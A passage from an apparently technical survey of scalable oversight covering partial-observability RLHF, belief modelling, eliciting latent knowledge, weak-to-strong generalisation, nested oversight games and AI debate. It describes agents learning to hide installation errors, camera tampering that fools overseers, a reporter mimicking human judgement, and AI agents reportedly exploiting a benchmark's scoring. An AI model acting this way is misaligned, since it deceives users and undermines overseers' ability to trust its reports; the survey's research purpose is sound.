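| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |

The policy that hides errors gets the best ratings, although showing them is better. A more suspicious user would prevent this, because once she believes a hidden failure is more than 50 per cent likely, a silent log looks worse to her than an error message.

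Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if the person overestimates its value by more on average and the policy looks better to her. They also define overjustification, in which the person underestimates the policy by less than she does the reference policy, but its true value is lower. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

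They prove that if each sequence produces a fixed observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. This follows because a policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so its average overestimate must be larger (deceptive inflation), its average underestimate must be smaller (overjustification), or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

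Suspicion does not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the agent has to install NumPy, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds unless the agent requests a long report that the user would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 6 points without the report and 4 with it, failure is worth −2 and always shows an error, and success and failure are equally likely. The quiet installation is then worth 2 on average, the reported one 1 and doing nothing 0. A user who thinks a silent log has a 10 per cent chance of meaning success values it at 0.6. Doing nothing always leaves a silent log, so it looks worth 0.6 to her, while the quiet installation looks worth −0.7 and the reported one 1. The agent therefore learns to write reports. If she puts the chance at 50 per cent, she values a silent log at 3 and the agent learns to do nothing. No level of trust makes the quiet installation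 look best, because it sometimes leaves an error and doing nothing never does.

The errors arise because the user doesn't know how the agent behaves. If she knew its exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her average rating would be correct even if she never looked at a log, but she would then have little need for the feedback.

### What the feedback cannot separate

The learner in these examples goes wrong partly because it treats the user as if she saw everything. A learner that was given her beliefs could account for them, and Lang and colleagues work out how much this would help.

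The returns of all possible sequences form a vector G, and the user's beliefs form a matrix B with a row of probabilities for each observation. Her ratings depend only on the product B·G, so adding a vector G′ to the returns leaves every rating unchanged if B·G′ = 0. Some assignment of rewards to individual states must also be able to produce the new returns. By the theorem, the return functions compatible with her feedback are exactly those of the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ meets both conditions. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

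In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Suppose the user thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it was. Her rating of 6 then fixes only a weighted average: a quarter of the reward for success with errors hidden plus three quarters of the reward for success with errors shown. Both rewards could be 6, or the first could be 12 and the second 4. In the second case, hiding errors earns 4 points on average and showing them earns 1, so a learner with a perfect model of the user's beliefs might still learn to hide errors. Her feedback is equally consistent with even larger rewards for hiding them.

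Ratings from a second setting can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. A silent log could mean a hidden failure, worth h, or a skipped installation, worth k. If the user thinks a hidden failure is 25 per cent likely and rates the log −1, then 0.25h + 0.75k = −1. If she thinks a hidden failure is 75 per cent likely on another machine and rates its silent logs −3, then 0.75h + 0.25k = −3. The only solution to both equations is h = −4 and k = 0. They can be solved together because the condition about individual states requires an outcome to have the same value wherever it occurs.

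Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated user whose beliefs they had specified. A learner that accounted for the user's limited view found the best policy in three of four test cases, while one that ignored it found the best policy in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because, according to the theory, the feedback in that case was not enough to identify the best policy.

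### Modelling the overseer's beliefs

Nobody forms a probability distribution over everything a software agent might have done, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces that distribution with features, the handful of properties a person has in mind when she judges an output. In one of the paper's motivating cases, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have credited the approval to grasping.

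Their belief model has four parts: the features the evaluator cares about; the true strength of each feature in every possible output, called the ontology; the strength she believes each feature has when she sees a given observation; and any advance knowledge about which weights she might put on the features. An output's true value is the weighted sum of its true feature strengths, and her rating is the same weighted sum using the strengths she believes the features have. The learner knows everything except the weights.

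Suppose an evaluator of computer code gives one point for valid code and subtracts five for a security hole. If she misses the hole in a valid program, she rates it at 1. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings don't depend on how she values holes, and even a reward function that adds points for holes fits them perfectly. But if she notices the hole in a second valid program, she rates that program at −4, and the difference between the two ratings shows that she gives holes a weight of −5. The learner can then infer that the first program is really worth −4, even though she never finds its hole.

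Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. A model is complete if the true features of each possible output are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw in the outputs she rated. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In their example about stories for a child, four ratings determine the weights on four features, but three are enough if it is already known that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

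Knowing the evaluator's features exactly is a demanding requirement, but it can be relaxed. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other can produce. If a model covers the evaluator's and is also complete, any weights that reproduce her ratings give every output its correct value. For a model to cover the evaluator's, it is enough that the same linear formula translates its features into hers, for both their true strengths and the strengths she believes they have. A developer who doesn't know that the evaluator thinks in terms of "security holes" could use separate features for memory errors, leaked passwords and so on, provided they add up to her notion.

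The drawback is that a covering model needs more varied feedback. If the evaluator has noticed leaked passwords but never a memory error, her own model still determines what she thinks of memory errors, because she regards both as security holes, but the developer's model does not. If 10,000 features vary independently and the weights are not known in advance, completeness requires at least 10,000 ratings.

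Lang and Forré tentatively propose getting the features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. They draw on work with sparse autoencoders, which linearly translate a language model's internal activations into concepts people can interpret. If an evaluator's concepts are linear combinations of the model's internal features, those features might cover her belief model. A developer would adapt one network to represent what the evaluator believes about each observation, fit weights to her ratings, and then apply the same weights to features of what actually happened.

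### Whether anyone can know the belief model

A learner cannot infer the overseer's beliefs from her ratings alone. In the CUDA example, the user rates a silent log at −1 because she suspects, at 25 per cent, a hidden failure that would lose her 4 points. She would give the same rating if she were 80 per cent sure of a hidden failure and thought it would lose her only 1.25 points. A learner that accepted the second explanation would value hiding errors at about 2.4 points, more than the 2 points for showing them. Lang and colleagues cite a general result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner cannot infer both a person's values and the way she acts on them without further assumptions.

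The firm could ask her what she thinks happened. That would help with a silent log, but how accurate her answer must be depends on the case. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, although the constant in the bound can be large. If her suspicions on the two machines are 25 and 75 per cent and the learner takes the 75 for 80, it infers that a hidden failure is worth −3.7, when the true value is −4. If her suspicions are 25 and 30 per cent and the learner takes the 30 for 35, it infers −2.5. The five-point error does far more damage in the second case because the two ratings provide almost the same information.

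The ontology is even harder to obtain. In the code example, the learner can correct the evaluator's rating only because the belief model records that the program has a hole she missed. Someone or something else has to detect that hole, because the evaluator can't. Lang and Forré note that a belief model is of interest only when it is easier to know than the values themselves. A model with the single feature "goodness" always represents the feedback correctly, but writing it down requires knowing how good every output is. In the example of the lawyer who overlooks the clash between two clauses, the method needs a reliable detector of such clashes and uses her ratings to learn how much they matter. That would be useful, but it leaves the detection to the foundation model.

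### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether an AI system's own knowledge can fill this gap. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

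The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict the video it produces. ARC proposes training a reporter, an additional output of the same network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label examples only when they are sure of the answer, so the training examples come from simple break-ins with obvious tampering.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator reads the answer off the predictor's internal state. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. On 1,000 simple break-ins that people labelled correctly, both reporters get every answer right and so have the same training loss. Adding more simple examples would not separate them. They differ only when the tampering is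 too subtle for people to notice, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

This has the same structure as the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, but ARC used a game instead of proving a theorem. One side proposes a training method and the other looks for a conceivable case where it fails. The test case here assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, but that their variables differ. The person's might include "where the diamond is", while the predictor's record what occupies each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI system's model of the world and the person's. Lang and Forré's linear translation is a mathematical version of such a map.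 Their theorem applies if the translation exists, and the vault shows why training on human answers might not find it. If the AI system's features for "what actually happened" only encode what a person would believe, the belief model loses the distinction it depends on between what happened and what the person believes happened.

Adding cameras, the obvious alternative, corresponds to taking a majority vote over several sources. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not good enough. A capable system that plans to make the video look good has a reason to defeat all the cameras at once, so we can't assume any fixed limit on the number of corrupt sources.

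Since the data do not distinguish between the reporters, the Alignment Research Center also looked for ways to make training favour the translator. *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answers as if it were real. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more truthful than the simulator's. If simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating, so is this strategy. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

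All this assumes that the labels are correct. If people mislabel 10 of the 1,000 break-ins, the direct translator answers those 10 correctly but is marked wrong, while the human simulator repeats the errors and scores perfectly. Training then favours the simulator over the translator, just as it can reward a strong model for copying the mistakes of the weaker model that labelled its data.

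## When a weaker model supervises a stronger one

A strong model can end up more accurate than the weaker model that labelled its training data, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. If the same happens when people do the labelling, an overseer need not be right about everything, and nobody has to model her beliefs, because the strong model's own knowledge makes up for some of her mistakes. The theory is mostly about which mistakes a strong model can correct.

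### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

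PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller),

where each term is a model's accuracy against the correct labels. If the labeller scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 0.5.

The models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest labellers and over 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, which was the task closest to real oversight.

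Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. None of their methods worked in every setting.

Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), have kept the same three training steps and the same measure. The student's advantage over its labeller can disappear when the labeller works on data unlike its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs, and the student did worse than its labeller on 11 of 19 kinds of degradation. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained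 on weak labels and models trained on correct ones, and proposes learning which labels to trust.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports the highest recent PGR. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four published methods, using a labeller with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and reached 0.23. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. In its technical write-up, Anthropic says that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and that the bottleneck is now finding measures that agents can optimise without overfitting.

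Overfitting is a particular danger here because computing a PGR requires the correct labels. A search that keeps whatever raises the PGR therefore uses information that the weak overseer is supposed to lack. The resulting method may still work on tasks that nobody can judge, but a high PGR on tasks with an answer key is only indirect evidence that it will.

### The misfit bound

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove that under certain conditions the student must improve on its labeller, and they quantify the improvement. The models predict a number, such as a risk score for a contract. The distance d between two rules is the average squared difference between their predictions. Let f be the target function, w the labeller's rule and s the student's rule. The student picks s from a class of rules V to minimise d(s, w), its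 disagreement with the labels, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The class V contains the target, so the setting is realisable for the student, and V is convex, which means that any weighted average of two rules in V is also in V. Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w).

The student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the misfit, which is the student's disagreement with the labeller. If the labeller's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

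The proof applies Pythagoras' theorem to the triangle with corners w, s and f. The student's rule s is the point of V closest to w. Since V is convex and contains s and f, it contains the line segment between them. If the angle at s were less than 90 degrees, a short step from s towards f would reach a point of V closer to w than s is, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so d(w, f), the square of the opposite side, is at least d(s, f) + d(s, w), the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

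In algebra, moving a fraction t of the way from s to f changes the squared distance to w by

t² × d(s, f) + 2t × E[(f − s)(s − w)],

where E is the average over inputs. This change can't be negative. For small t the second term dominates, so E[(f − s)(s − w)] is at least zero. Expanding d(w, f) gives d(s, f) + d(s, w) plus twice that average, which proves the bound.

When V consists of all weighted sums of some fixed features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the bound is an equality. V usually has this form when developers train only the last layer of a network. The labeller's error then splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the example, the student copies the first part (0.20) and filters out the second (0.10).

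The firm can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, because it only compares the student with the labels. It would then know that training had removed at least 0.10 of error, but not how much remained. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also replaces the convex class with mixtures of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

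### When the student cannot represent the target

The assumption that V contains the target matters more. If the best rule in V has an error of ε, the bound of Charikar and colleagues gains a term of order √ε. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, as large as the misfit in the example. With n labels, the bound also has terms that shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

These terms were visible in the paper's experiments. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the students' errors exceeded "labeller's error minus misfit" for all eight labellers, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The formula still identified the best student. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one did the labelling, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. A misfit of 0.10 can therefore mean that the student is better or worse than its labeller by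 about that much, depending on which model represents the task better. With little pretraining data, the larger network learned the worse representation, so size alone doesn't show which model that is.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which nobody can tell the two cases apart. Suppose a contract has three unrelated features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The labeller gives the score 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so it learns 2u + z and has a misfit of 1. The true score is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

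| True score | Labeller's error | Student's error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | Worse by 1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | Better by 3 |

The contracts, labels and trained student are the same in both rows, so the effect of training is not identifiable from them. Li and Cai prove that any procedure without correct labels gets the direction of the effect wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If the student could represent the target, the improvement would have to equal the misfit of 1, so the effect would be identifiable.

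Li and Cai mainly study how to choose between several labellers. Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because the student filters out label errors it cannot represent. In one of their constructions, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because only in the first does the large error lie outside what the student can represent. A few correct labels can help a lot with the choice. With m labellers, the number of correct labels needed to choose well depends on at most m − 1 unknown directions, however many features the student has. Li and Cai assume that the student's training is linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

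### Correct neighbours outweigh wrong ones

A second line of theory assumes that similar inputs mostly have the same correct answer and that the student treats them alike. It doesn't require squared loss or a convex class. Suppose 100 film reviews are all paraphrases of one another, and the labeller gets 10 of them wrong. A student that gives paraphrases the same label must disagree with the labeller on either 10 reviews or 90. If it minimises disagreement, it labels all 100 correctly.

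Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into an error bound. Let α be the labeller's error rate, D the rate at which the student disagrees with the labels, and R the rate at which it corrects a wrong label. When there are two possible labels, the student's error rate is exactly

D + α − 2R.

Adding D and α counts each corrected label twice, as a disagreement in D and as a labeller's mistake in α, even though the student gets it right. The bound therefore depends on showing that R is large.

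To do this, they assume a property they call expansion. Whenever a sufficiently large group of correctly labelled inputs from the relevant family makes up a fraction p of all the correctly labelled ones, its neighbours must include at least a fraction c × p of the mislabelled ones. If the student is right about the group and gives neighbours the same answer, it must also be right about those mislabelled inputs. For a student that is consistent everywhere and doesn't disagree with the labels too often, the theorem bounds the error rate by D + α − 1.5cα. Inconsistent inputs add a further term to this bound.

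The paper's test case uses a deliberately crude labeller. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student is a simple classifier on top of a network that turns text into lists of numbers. Among truly negative reviews that received a label, α was 11 per cent, D was 12 per cent and the estimated c was 0.85. The formula gives a bound of 9 per cent and a sharper version gives 5 per cent. The student's highest error rate in five runs was 4 per cent.

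For truly positive reviews, the labeller was wrong 33 per cent of the time and c was only about 0.5. The student's worst error rate was 35 per cent, within the sharper bound of 37 per cent but above the labeller's rate, so the student corrected some labels but added at least as many errors. On reviews with no label, the student was wrong 16 per cent of the time for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

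These values of c are estimates from a search that may have missed the worst group. Computing c also requires correct labels, so an overseer couldn't use it as a check on a task she can't judge. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan offer it only as evidence that their assumption is realistic.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

Suppose the labeller approves every contract with an uncapped indemnity, whatever its other terms. If the student can represent that habit, it can match the labels exactly, so the misfit is zero and the bound of Charikar and colleagues gives no improvement on the error of 0.30. The argument from neighbours also fails. Rewording the indemnity doesn't change the label, so the mislabelled contracts have no correctly labelled neighbours. That makes c zero and the bound D + α, which is never below the labeller's own error rate.

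A student can also copy a simple rule because it lacks the consistency that the second theory requires. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan describe a student that only counts words. It can give weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce every label, and learn nothing about any other word. Replacing "incredible" with "superb" would change its prediction. The more capable student did better partly because it couldn't fit the labeller's mistakes without making errors on other examples.

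For a student to learn more than its labeller knows, something may therefore have to stop it from imitating the labeller perfectly. Burns and colleagues expected that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Even with limited data, their students often became less accurate as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but they could find that point only by using the correct labels.

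Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones did, although training rewarded agreement. That is encouraging, but a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. A future system, trained on a great deal of human writing, will probably have a good internal model of how people judge, which would make a person's mistakes much easier to learn, as with the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Another is that pretraining text already contains human-level answers to the test tasks, while superhuman answers may be harder to draw out.

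*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by the advantage they give the student, which may be a richer class of rules, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or training that stops early. It then examines whether the student needs any of these advantages, starting with a case in which the labeller and the student fit the same class of linear rules and the student trains until it converges.

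In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student already has the relevant feature from pretraining, and the weak labels only have to identify it. The labeller's errors help limit how precisely the student can find that feature. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In some regimes, the student improves if and only if a certain held-out part of the target is negligible compared with the labeller's error. Neither paper provides a way to recognise, from the labels alone, a mistake that the student has learned perfectly.

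### Chains of supervision

If a small step up in capability works better than a large one, people could check a slightly stronger model, which then helps to check a still stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, placing two models of intermediate size between the labeller and the final student. This improved the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in predicting human preferences.

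The misfit bound gives some reason for optimism about chains. If every model's class is convex and contains the target, no step can increase the error. An error of 0.30 might fall to 0.20 after the first step and, with a further misfit of 0.05, to at most 0.15 after the second. But when the classes are linear, any part of the error that every model can represent passes through the chain unchanged. Adding models doesn't remove the tendency to approve uncapped indemnities if each of them can learn it. And if the classes don't quite contain the target, each step can add error.

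A chain of training steps also isn't a contest, whereas a system that wants its work approved may actively try to get past the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model each step as a game that the overseer either wins or loses. They give each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the model under oversight, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

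1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50 per cent of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, about 24 per cent when it is 200 points behind, and about 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues had language models play each other in four games (Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames) and rated them from the results. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, a game rating is flat below some minimum of general ability, then rises linearly, then levels off. The slopes differed greatly. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the model under oversight more than the overseer.

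Engels and colleagues call a chain of such games nested scalable oversight. With n steps, each overseer faces a model whose general rating is higher than its own by 1/n of the total gap. If the overseer wins, the model it has just checked becomes the overseer for the next step. All n steps have to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the n winning probabilities. Engels and colleagues compute this product for every n from 1 to 20 and take the largest.

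In an invented case, both game ratings rise one point for each point of general rating. The final system's general rating is 800 points above the first overseer's, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent with the same general rating.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
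| 3 | 133 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. From the fifth step on, the added risk outweighs the benefit, so four steps are best, though oversight still fails two times in three. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general rating. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one step appears to be best, since a chain only adds chances to lose.

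For a system 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the others but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The rates fall further for stronger systems, with Debate levelling off near 50 per cent.

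The estimates are also extrapolations. The participating models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the forecast assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The models also deceived only because the experimenters instructed them to, and Engels and colleagues note that training models to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test. The method of calculation probably carries over best, and anyone could repeat it with newer models and harder games.

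### How failures add up

If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)^k. With a 5 per cent failure rate, ten steps succeed about 60 per cent of the time and twenty steps about 36 per cent. For ten steps to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in a thousand times. Developers might also have to repeat the chain for every new generation of systems, and Engels and colleagues derive a half-life for that case. If each chain fails 10 per cent of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half by the seventh repetition.

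Independence means that the outcome of one step doesn't change the odds at another. Suppose a chain has ten steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time, and it fails if any step does. If the steps are independent, the chain fails about 40 per cent of the time. If no two failures ever coincide, it fails 50 per cent of the time. If the steps share a blind spot, they might all fail on the same occasions, and the chain would then fail only 5 per cent of the time. So for fixed failure rates, a shared blind spot improves the chain's odds, but it makes each failure harder to notice because no later overseer would catch it.

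However, the failure rate may change from step to step. A developer who measures one step in isolation starts with an overseer whose behaviour is known. In a real chain, the overseer at step six is a model that passed step five, perhaps with a defect too small to count as a failure. Suppose the first step fails 1 per cent of the time and inherited defects raise the failure rate by half at each later step. The tenth step then fails about 38 per cent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 27 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

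## Debate before a judge who cannot compute the answer

Debate keeps a person as the judge however capable the systems become, whereas in a chain of overseers people make only the first check and models make the rest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

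"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, because each debater raises only the point most likely to win. A debate therefore follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments.

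### Moves as quantifiers

Suppose the question is whether a supplier can leave a contract without paying a penalty. The supplier takes a step, the client responds, and the supplier takes another step. The lawyer can work out whether any one sequence of steps ends in a penalty. Alice argues that the supplier can avoid the penalty, so she chooses the supplier's steps. Bob argues that it can't, so he chooses the client's.

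| Supplier's first step | Client's response | If the supplier then offers a refund | If the supplier then goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives notice now | Agrees | No penalty | Penalty |
| Gives notice now | Objects | Penalty | Penalty |
| Waits a month | Agrees | No penalty | Penalty |
| Waits a month | Objects | Penalty | No penalty |

If Alice opens with immediate notice, Bob objects and wins. If she opens by waiting, she has a good reply to either of Bob's responses, so the supplier can avoid the penalty and Alice wins if she plays well. The lawyer reads only one of the eight sequences. With 20 steps there would be more than a million sequences, and the lawyer would still read only one.

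That sequence proves little by itself. If Alice waits, Bob objects and Alice goes to arbitration, the lawyer sees that this ends without a penalty, but not what would have happened if Bob had agreed. The lawyer has to infer that agreeing would not have helped Bob, because he would have agreed if it had. This is why the theorem about debate assumes optimal play.

Alice's claim is ∃x ∀y ∃z. H(x, y, z), which means that there is a first step x such that, for every response y, there is a further step z for which the judge's verdict H is "no penalty". Alice's moves correspond to "there is" and Bob's to "for every". With no moves, a judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can decide the problems in the class P. With one move, the judge can check a solution that someone else has found, which gives the class NP. Each further move raises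 the class by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of moves in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers.

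The reason such a formula exists also shows how a debate can compress a long computation. Suppose 100 bits describe the complete state of a program. The program can run for up to 2^100 steps, about 10^30, before it repeats a state. Alice states its final state and its state halfway through. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

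Counting works the same way. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and might say 95 below 500 and 74 above. The upper half has only 73, so Bob picks it. After about ten divisions, Alice has to defend a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only done some addition and tested that one number.

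### Results that hold for any oracle

The judge's verdict H need not come from a computer program. Even if the judge consults a lawyer, Alice's moves still correspond to "there is" and Bob's to "for every". The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises, meaning that it holds whatever oracle the parties may query.

UK AISI's sequence of posts on debate requires that any result about interactive proofs meant to help with AI safety be provable without looking inside the verifier. We can ask a person questions, but nobody can write out a person's judgement as a circuit and manipulate it, so a proof that needs to do this does not apply when the verifier is a person.

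The most famous theorem about interactive proofs, that a single untrusted prover is enough for all of PSPACE when there is no oracle, fails this test. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, replacing "x and y" with the product xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier then checks the resulting polynomials at random points, where the variables need not be 0 or 1. The product xy still has a value at such points. At x = 3 and y = 5, for example, it is 15. But suppose the formula includes the lawyer's verdict on a clause, where the clause is written as a string of zeros and ones. The verifier would then need her verdict on a string whose first digit is 3, and her verdicts are defined only for strings of zeros and ones.

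Relative to a random oracle, with probability one, a single prover can no longer prove the answer to every problem in PSPACE to the verifier, but two competing provers still can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem also fails with black-box access. Without an oracle, the theorem lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits.

UK AISI calls its requirement a heuristic. The requirement does not apply where a verifier stronger than a person is available, and a result that meets it may still fail for other reasons. For example, a result may rely on an oracle shared by everyone, which models the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems.

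### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the 100-bit example, Alice's first message is the state after 2^99 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 20,000 years to find it. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. The assumption also hides a possible advantage for liars, because inventing a lie might take far less computation than refuting it.

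Doubly-efficient debate removes that advantage for a smaller class of problems. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do far less work than the honest debater. The model starts with a computation of T steps that a person could check in full, given enough time. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three moves:

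1. Debater A writes out every step of the computation.
2. Debater B names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one query to the oracle.

If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and B can find it by running the computation himself. If A's answer is right and she has written the steps out correctly, there is no faulty step for B to point out.

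This protocol can catch the clash between clauses 14 and 730. If the computation checks whether each pair of clauses is compatible, A writes out a verdict on every pair, B points to the verdict on clauses 14 and 730, and the lawyer reads only those two clauses. Nobody has to know in advance which clauses need to be compared, as long as B can find the pair and the lawyer can recognise the clash.

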